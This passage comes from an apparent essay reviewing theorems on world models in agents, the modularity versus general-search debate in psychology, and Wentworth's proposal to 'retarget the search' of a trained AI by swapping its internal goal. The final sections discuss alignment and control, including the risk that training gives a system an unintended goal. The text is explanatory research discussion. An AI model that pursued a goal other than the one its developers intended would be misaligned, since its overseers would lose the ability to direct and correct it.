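Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, an agent could look up its moves in a stored table without planning. The environment in their experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With ten attempts, there are 11 questions for each probability, one for each value of r from 0 to 10, so a table with 22,000 rows can hold every first move. Another 400 rows can give the next step from each state towards each state where the agent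 has to make its attempts.

An agent that follows these tables can be optimal on all 22,000 goals without ever predicting a result or comparing two plans, although whoever filled in the tables had to know something about the probabilities. The procedure uses only an agent's choices, so it recovers the same world model from this agent as from one that works out each answer by search.

The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds on every goal up to depth n, and a table covering all those goals would be enormous. But the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals, like the ones about the door, so it doesn't use the size of the full set to rule out tables. A shorter rule might also cover the other goals.

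In principle, a search could use an accurate recovered world model to plan for goals the agent had never trained on. But the agent would need a procedure that takes in the new goal and uses the model, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent has one.

### Nayebi's bets

Nayebi proves similar results for agents that choose partly at random, assuming only that their regret is low on average. He also covers agents that can't see the whole state of their environment, which makes it possible to ask what they have to remember.

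His proofs reduce prediction to bets between two outcomes. Suppose a robot passes a light that is red or green, then reaches a junction that looks the same either way. Its charger is on the left with probability 0.75 after a red light and 0.25 after a green one. The robot has to bet on whether turning left would lead to the charger.

Let m be the margin, the distance between the probability of the event and one half, and let w be the probability that the robot makes the worse bet. Its regret is exactly

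δ = w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

Here the margin m is 0.25, so the regret is two-thirds of w. If the robot makes the worse bet 10% of the time, it wins with probability 0.70 instead of 0.75. This is a relative shortfall of one-fifteenth, or two-thirds of 10%. When the margin is close to zero, even a robot that always makes the worse bet has little regret, so we can infer little about its predictions from low regret.

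Bets at even odds also can't reveal exact probabilities. The woman, for example, doesn't need to distinguish a 60% forecast from a 70% one. Nayebi shows that bets against lotteries with different known odds reveal probabilities approximately. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, it is at most 0.15.

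The model recovered in this way can predict what will follow from an action, but not always what would have followed from a different one. Suppose a hidden coin toss determines whether a lamp lights up. In one world the lamp's switch does nothing, and in another flipping it reverses the result. In both worlds, the lamp lights up half the time for each position of the switch, but only in the second would a lamp that lit up have stayed dark with the switch in the other position. A planner that only looks ahead doesn't need this information.

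#### Histories that need opposite bets

If the robot's memory is the same after a red light as after a green one, it must bet on the left with the same probability, q, in both cases. After red, it makes the worse bet with probability 1 − q, and after green with probability q. These probabilities add up to 1, so its average regret is one-third however it bets.

Nayebi generalises this to any collection of histories and tests. Draw two histories that end with the same observation, and draw a test. The confused mass is the probability that the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the histories even though the test calls for opposite bets on them, each with a margin of at least γ. The average regret is then at least

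confused mass × c(γ)/2, where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ).

So an agent with low regret can't often confuse histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

Corollary 3, which Nayebi calls "informational modularity", applies this to tests that fall into separate blocks. If a test comes from block i with probability pᵢ, the confused mass within that block is at most

2 × average regret / (pᵢ × c(γ)).

When the margin is 0.25, c(γ) is ⅔. With two equally likely blocks and an average regret of 0.01, the confused mass in each block is then at most 0.02 / (½ × ⅔) = 0.06. The limit is looser for rarer blocks, because an agent can do badly on them without adding much to its average regret.

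#### Two memories that pass the same tests

Suppose the robot also hears a bell or doesn't, and this tells it whether a door ahead is probably locked. One block of tests asks about the charger, which depends on the light (bit x), and the other asks about the door, which depends on the bell (bit y). Here are two ways to store what the robot needs:

| Light (x) | Bell (y) | Two switches | One dial |
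|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Silent | Down, down | Position 1 |
| Red | Ringing | Down, up | Position 3 |
| Green | Silent | Up, down | Position 4 |
| Green | Ringing | Up, up | Position 2 |

The first memory has a separate switch for each block of tests. The second has a single dial with its four positions in a scrambled order. If the first switch jams, the robot loses its record of the light but keeps its record of the bell, whereas it loses both records if the dial jams.

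Both memories have different states for any two histories that call for different bets, so the robot's confused mass would be zero in both blocks with either one. It could also place the same bets with either memory and have the same regret. Low regret therefore requires the robot to keep both bits, but doesn't require it to keep them in separate parts.

The blocks don't have to correspond to different subjects, because the corollary is the earlier result about memory applied to each block of tests separately. If someone tossed a coin to assign each question about the charger and the door to one of two groups, the corollary would still apply. With the same margin and regret, and groups of equal probability, the limit would again be 0.06, but nobody would expect the robot to have a module for each group.

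Another of Nayebi's results shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same tests and their memories contain no unnecessary distinctions, then each memory is an invertible recoding of the other. The switches and the dial are related in this way, so they are equivalent under the theory.

Nayebi's discussion lists "modular decomposition" among the consequences of task demands. If this means that an agent has separate components, the corollary doesn't support it. Similarly, his result about changing regimes, meaning conditions that reverse the best bet, shows that an agent's memory must distinguish them when the difference matters, but not that a separate variable must track them. An agent could therefore have the variables he compares to moods or emotions, but it doesn't need them.

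### Other extensions from 2026

In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculate how much we learn about an environment from a policy that is optimal for a single goal. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible, where some states give more reward than others. If the environment has n states and m actions, and every possible set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, we learn exactly n log₂ m bits.

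The proof relies on symmetry. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that assign one action to each state. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an environment where another is best, so every policy is optimal in an equal share of environments. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to 1/mⁿ of the original set.

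For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, which is very little for an environment with 1,900 independent transition probabilities. A table listing one of five actions for each of 20 states contains exactly the same amount of information. A policy that takes the same action in every state would also convey 46 bits if it were optimal, because it is optimal in so few environments. The result measures what an observer can infer from the policy, and Harwood and colleagues say they are making no claim about the form of an internal world model.

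*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem by Richens and colleagues to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. This answers the worry that an agent could succeed by randomising instead of learning about its environment. The theorem for random choices requires a regret below one half because an agent that knows nothing can keep its regret from exceeding one half. If it chooses each bet by tossing a coin, it wins half the time whatever the probabilities are.

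Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to succeed only on goals with two alternatives. The number of these goals grows exponentially with depth, whereas the number of all goals grows doubly exponentially. The theorem therefore applies to more agents, but it doesn't support a stronger conclusion about their architecture, because a stored policy has fewer goals to cover.

Nayebi groups *Affordances enable partial world modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) with results on recovering a model in fully observed environments. Recovering a model from an agent's choices can't by itself show whether the agent plans or looks up the same choices in a table.

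### What would a theorem about structure need?

A theorem can show that selection favours the two switches over the dial only if it has a premise that distinguishes them. A penalty on the amount of stored information doesn't distinguish them, because both memories hold the same two bits. For the same reason, Wentworth's requirement of minimal storage determines the content of M but not its format.

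A penalty for reading the memory could distinguish the switches from the dial. Suppose one circuit answers questions about the charger and another about the door, and each needs one entry for every signal it can receive. Each circuit then needs two entries with switches and four with the dial, so the totals are four and eight. With ten bits and a circuit for each, the totals would be 20 and 10,240. A penalty on entries would therefore favour separate storage, as long as most questions depend on only one bit. The theorem would also have to show that the selection process includes this penalty, and that no design that mixes the bits in some other way incurs a lower penalty.

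The obvious premise for a theorem about search is a limit on the agent's size. A small agent can't store a separate answer for every deep goal, but it might still follow a short rule, so the theorem would also have to assume environments too irregular for such rules. Bäckström and Jonsson's result on the limits of compact plans might help by showing that a small agent has to do a lot of computation before it acts. The theorem would still have to show that this computation generates and compares plans, which requires a definition of search precise enough to test against any program.

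A theorem would also need a premise about the path that selection takes. The results on regret apply to any agent that performs well enough, regardless of how it arose, so they can't show which of two equally good agents gradient descent will reach first. A modular structure can be derived from the solvable model of varying goals because the model specifies both what the structure consists of and how selection changes each entry. A comparable proof for a neural network would have to follow its parameters through training, as Wang and colleagues did for their simplified Transformer.

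## Can one agent be modular and have general-purpose search?

In an older dispute, psychologists treated modules and general-purpose mechanisms as alternatives. Evolutionary psychologists argued that natural selection would have filled the mind with specialised modules, because a general problem solver would have been too slow and needed too much information. If they are right, selection for modules is evidence against general-purpose search.

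### The case for specialists

Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue in *Origins of domain specificity* that different problems usually need different solutions, so a mechanism that handles several problems has to compromise. Vervet monkeys, for example, have a separate alarm call for each of their main predators. The leopard call sends them up a tree, the eagle call makes them look up or dive into the bushes, and the snake call makes them stand up and search the grass. With a single general alarm, they wouldn't know which of these to do.

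Cosmides and Tooby also argue that a mind with only general mechanisms couldn't have evolved at all:

- What counts as a mistake depends on the problem. Avoiding relatives is a good rule for choosing a mate but a bad one for deciding whom to help, so a general learner has no single standard of error.
- Nobody can learn some useful rules in one lifetime. In evolutionary theory, it pays to help a relative if the cost is less than the benefit multiplied by how closely the two are related. But someone who helps a cousin never sees whether she helped the right amount.
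- A system without specialised knowledge has to consider every option, and the options multiply. With ten options at each of five steps, there are already 100,000 plans.

In *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, Carruthers adds that a general learner would either have to do its tasks one at a time, which causes delays, or handle many at once, which he thinks would require modules anyway. He puts more weight on an argument about computation. If the mind is a kind of computer, and no computer can search all its information before each decision, then the mind must consist largely of parts that each use only a little of its information.

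He also cites experiments on rats that had seen food in a corner of a rectangular enclosure. After the experimenters disoriented them, the rats searched equally often in the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one, which has the same shape. They did this even when a strong scent or a pattern on one wall would have distinguished the corners. Rats can use such cues in other situations, but whatever guided their search here apparently didn't. Young children behave the same way, and so do adults who have to repeat speech during the task.

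### General mechanisms with a library

Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, proposes an alternative he calls the library model, in which general reasoning mechanisms draw on specialised bodies of knowledge, some of them innate. A person could use the same reasoning process to choose food and to choose a mate, drawing on different knowledge for each.

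The library model avoids all three problems that Cosmides and Tooby raise. A general mechanism can have innate information about what counts as a mistake in each area and about how much to help relatives. It can also use specialised knowledge to rule out most options. Their arguments therefore show at most that the mind isn't a blank slate. Their conclusion almost allows for the library model, since it requires mechanisms that "have domain-specific procedures, or operate over domain-specific representations, or both".

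Selective impairments don't settle the question either. Samuels discusses tests in which people predict where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. Autistic adolescents and adults, even those with normal IQs, had considerable difficulty with these tests, while people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that often lowers IQ, routinely passed them. Autism might impair a module for reasoning about minds, or a body of knowledge that a general mechanism uses. Removing part of a neural network can leave the same ambiguity, because losing the information for a task can look just like losing the process that performs it.

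### Does selection have to produce specialists?

Woodward and Cowie, in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules*, object that no one has shown that evolution must produce modular minds. Whether specialised or general mechanisms are fitter depends on how variable the environment is, how harmful different mistakes are and how many resources each ability takes to build. They cite evidence that the climate and social life of early humans were unstable, which would have favoured fast learning and flexible behaviour.

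Cosmides and Tooby point out that selection can't prepare a species for problems its ancestors never met, so success on novel modern problems doesn't explain how the mind evolved. But Ruthenis's argument about novelty still applies if our ancestors kept meeting unfamiliar problems.

Woodward and Cowie also reject the assumption that each function has its own mechanism, because evolution usually adapts existing parts to new functions. Feathers, for instance, kept animals warm before they helped them fly. A list of the problems our ancestors solved therefore doesn't show how many mechanisms they used.

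Wheeler and Atkinson, in *Domains, Brains and Evolution*, tentatively suggest how selection could favour a relatively general mechanism. A crab's shell protects it both from predators that cut with pincers and from predators that crush. A specialised defence might work better against pincers, but a crab with only that defence would soon be crushed. So when several related pressures act at the same time, a mechanism that copes with all of them can do better than one specialised for a single pressure. However, a crab with a separate specialised defence against each kind of predator might do better still, if it had the resources to grow them all.

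Wheeler and Atkinson also question their own example. If the attacks are similar enough for one shell to stop them all, they might count as a single problem, which would make the shell specialised. Wheeler and Atkinson see no grounds for choosing between the two descriptions. A route-finding program is similarly ambiguous because it is general in accepting any destination but specialised in finding only routes. It is therefore more useful to ask what range of goals a mechanism accepts than whether it is general.

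### A general search can be a module

Part of the dispute is only about what "module" means. Cosmides and Tooby's modules are specialised by subject, and *Modularity in Cognition* argues that critics of massive modularity ignore this emphasis on specialised functions. But a part can also count as a module because it has a narrow interface with the rest of the system, whatever its subject. A pocket calculator takes in a few numbers and returns another, whether the numbers are rents or wages. Similarly, a search procedure that takes in a goal and returns a plan can be a module even if it accepts many kinds of goals.

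Carruthers describes something close to this, although he is arguing for a mind made mostly of modules. He imagines a practical reasoning module that takes in the animal's strongest desire, P, and searches for a belief of the form "if Q, then P". If the animal can do Q now, it does. Otherwise, the module searches for a way to bring about Q, and continues in this way up to a limited number of steps. If it reaches the limit, it moves on to the next desire. For example, a thirsty animal may believe that it can drink if it gets to the river, and that following a path will get it there, so it follows the path.

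Almost any belief could be a link in such a chain, so this module isn't specialised by subject. Carruthers calls it a module because it can do very little with the beliefs it finds, and because it could have its own evolved function and its own place in the brain. He accepts that human planning is far more flexible.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought perception was modular but reasoning wasn't, used a stricter standard. His most important criterion was encapsulation, meaning that a system can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that information a system looks up while working can't count as part of its input, or every system would trivially be encapsulated. Carruthers's module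 looks up beliefs from all over memory, so it fails this test. It could still have a narrow interface if only a few beliefs pass through at a time.

### The dispute about speed

Calling a search procedure a module doesn't make it faster. It is still unclear whether one general procedure with specialised knowledge can be fast enough, and use few enough resources, to compete with a set of specialists.

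Wheeler and Atkinson find some evidence in robotics. Shakey, an early robot that moved blocks between rooms, combined a general planner with information about its simple surroundings. It worked, but very slowly, even though little around it changed. Rodney Brooks and colleagues later built robots with no central planner, using specialised layers such as one for avoiding obstacles and one for exploring. These robots could respond in real time in ordinary, changing environments. But they had newer hardware, and their tasks, such as collecting drink cans, probably needed less planning than Shakey's.

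Carruthers objected to the library model on grounds of speed. People reason quickly about other minds, but he thought a general mechanism should be slow at this because people know so much about other minds. Samuels replied that chess players also use a lot of knowledge quickly, though it is implausible that they have a chess module. He added that a brain that processes information in parallel need not slow down in proportion to how much knowledge it stores. These replies answer the objection, but they aren't evidence that general search is fast, because experienced chess players may be using stored responses.

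A general mechanism also has to find the relevant part of its library. Wheeler and Atkinson point out that rules about what is relevant don't solve this by themselves, because the system first has to find the relevant rule. Carruthers's module narrows the search by looking only for beliefs that lead to its goal. But if ten beliefs lead to each goal, it still has 100,000 chains to consider after five steps. A heuristic that picked the two most promising beliefs at each step would reduce that to 32. General search therefore competes best when the same heuristics work for many goals, as Wentworth expects.

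An agent could also use specialists for urgent problems and general-purpose search for the rest. A vervet that stopped to plan after hearing a leopard call might not survive, but it can take longer to decide where to look for food.

### Separate goal, model and search

If search can be a module, an agent can combine modularity and general-purpose search in the structure that Wentworth expects, with a world model, a goal and a search process in separate parts. The goal would be an input to the search. An agent planning a route would then have to change only its world model if a road closed, and only its goal if it wanted to go somewhere else.

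Desert ants show part of this arrangement. According to Carruthers, an ant records the distance and direction between its nest and a food source. It can use this information to carry food home or to go back for more, so the information isn't tied to one goal. But this takes hardly any search, because the ant walks in a straight line either way.

Some interfaces in the combined design would be narrower than others. In the irregular road network with 1,000 places, specifying a destination takes 10 bits. A search that examines 500 places has to read the four neighbours of each, at 10 bits per neighbour, for a total of 20,000 bits, or half the map. Judged by how much information passes to the search from each, the goal is much more clearly separate from the search than the map is. Better heuristics would narrow the interface with the map by reducing the number of places the search has to examine.

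The agent also needs a way to choose its goal. Woodward and Cowie argue that a mind made of modules must somehow decide which module's output matters, what outcome to aim for and how to achieve it. They think a fixed ranking of modules would be too rigid, and that a module that made all these decisions would in effect be a general central processor. The combined design includes such a processor to work out how to achieve an outcome, but doesn't specify how the agent chooses which outcome to pursue.

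### Replacing the goal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth (2022) proposes using this structure to redirect AI systems. Engineers would find the system's internal concept of what they want it to pursue, such as the user's intention. They would then find its search process and make that concept the search's goal. They would probably have to do this repeatedly during training, so that the system didn't start pursuing something else first.

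Wentworth calls this "retargeting the search". It would address the risk that training gives a system a goal other than the intended one. It wouldn't help engineers choose the right goal, and he doesn't consider it robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

The method needs the goal to be a separate module so that engineers can replace it without changing much of the system. It also needs general-purpose search so that the system can turn the new goal into a plan.

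A system can search without having a separate goal. Suppose a navigation program stores a rough estimate of the distance to Seattle for each of 1,000 junctions. At each junction, it compares all the routes three junctions ahead and takes the one that ends at the junction with the lowest estimate. The program searches, but its destination is stored only in the estimates, so an engineer would need to replace about 1,000 of them to redirect it to Sacramento.

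A commenter on Wentworth's essay makes a similar point about Stockfish. Its search could in principle serve another goal, but it depends on heuristics for judging who will win and on tables of solved endgames. These would be little help if the goal were to finish the game with as many pawns as possible. (The commenter's own example is having the highest possible number of pawns at any point, but every player achieves that before the first move.) Wentworth expects a general-purpose search to avoid this problem by producing its own heuristics and using others that depend on the environment rather than the goal.

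Brooks's robots have modules but no search. Each layer connects the robot's sensors to its motors for one kind of behaviour, and higher layers can override lower ones. Engineers can add a layer without redesigning the others, but no part of the robot takes in a goal and works out how to achieve it. Engineers would have to build a new layer to make a can-collecting robot deliver letters.

### Would trained systems have a goal to replace?

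Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether trained systems would have the structure that Wentworth needs. *Highlights* (2023) reprints much of their discussion. Shah argued that an efficient system might consider only a few plans, so most of the optimization would happen while generating them. For example, choosing the best of ten plans takes about 3.3 bits of optimization, but narrowing a million possible plans down to those ten takes about 16.6. Changing the goal used for the final choice would have little effect if the system still generated plans suited to the old goal.

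Shah also asked why gradient descent wouldn't build shortcuts for a system's final goal into its search, if that goal never changed. Wentworth replied that the system would need to call the same search on many different subproblems. Engineers would replace only the goal of the outermost call, which starts the whole process.

This is a good answer if the outermost call uses the same procedure as the others, because it then has to receive its goal through the same input, even if that goal never changes. But training might produce a separate procedure for the final goal. Shah accepted that Wentworth's design was plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He still expected trained systems to be more specialised, with search playing a smaller role.

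They also disagreed about retargeting a person's search. Wentworth thought that someone who understood an adult's brain well enough, and could edit it, could do this, since people already take on all sorts of goals at work. He expected the result to be quite different from a normal human, because the person would pursue a single goal relentlessly. Shah doubted that retargeting would be easy. Wentworth himself thinks that most people act mainly on stored responses, and replacing the goal of a search wouldn't directly change habits that don't depend on the search.
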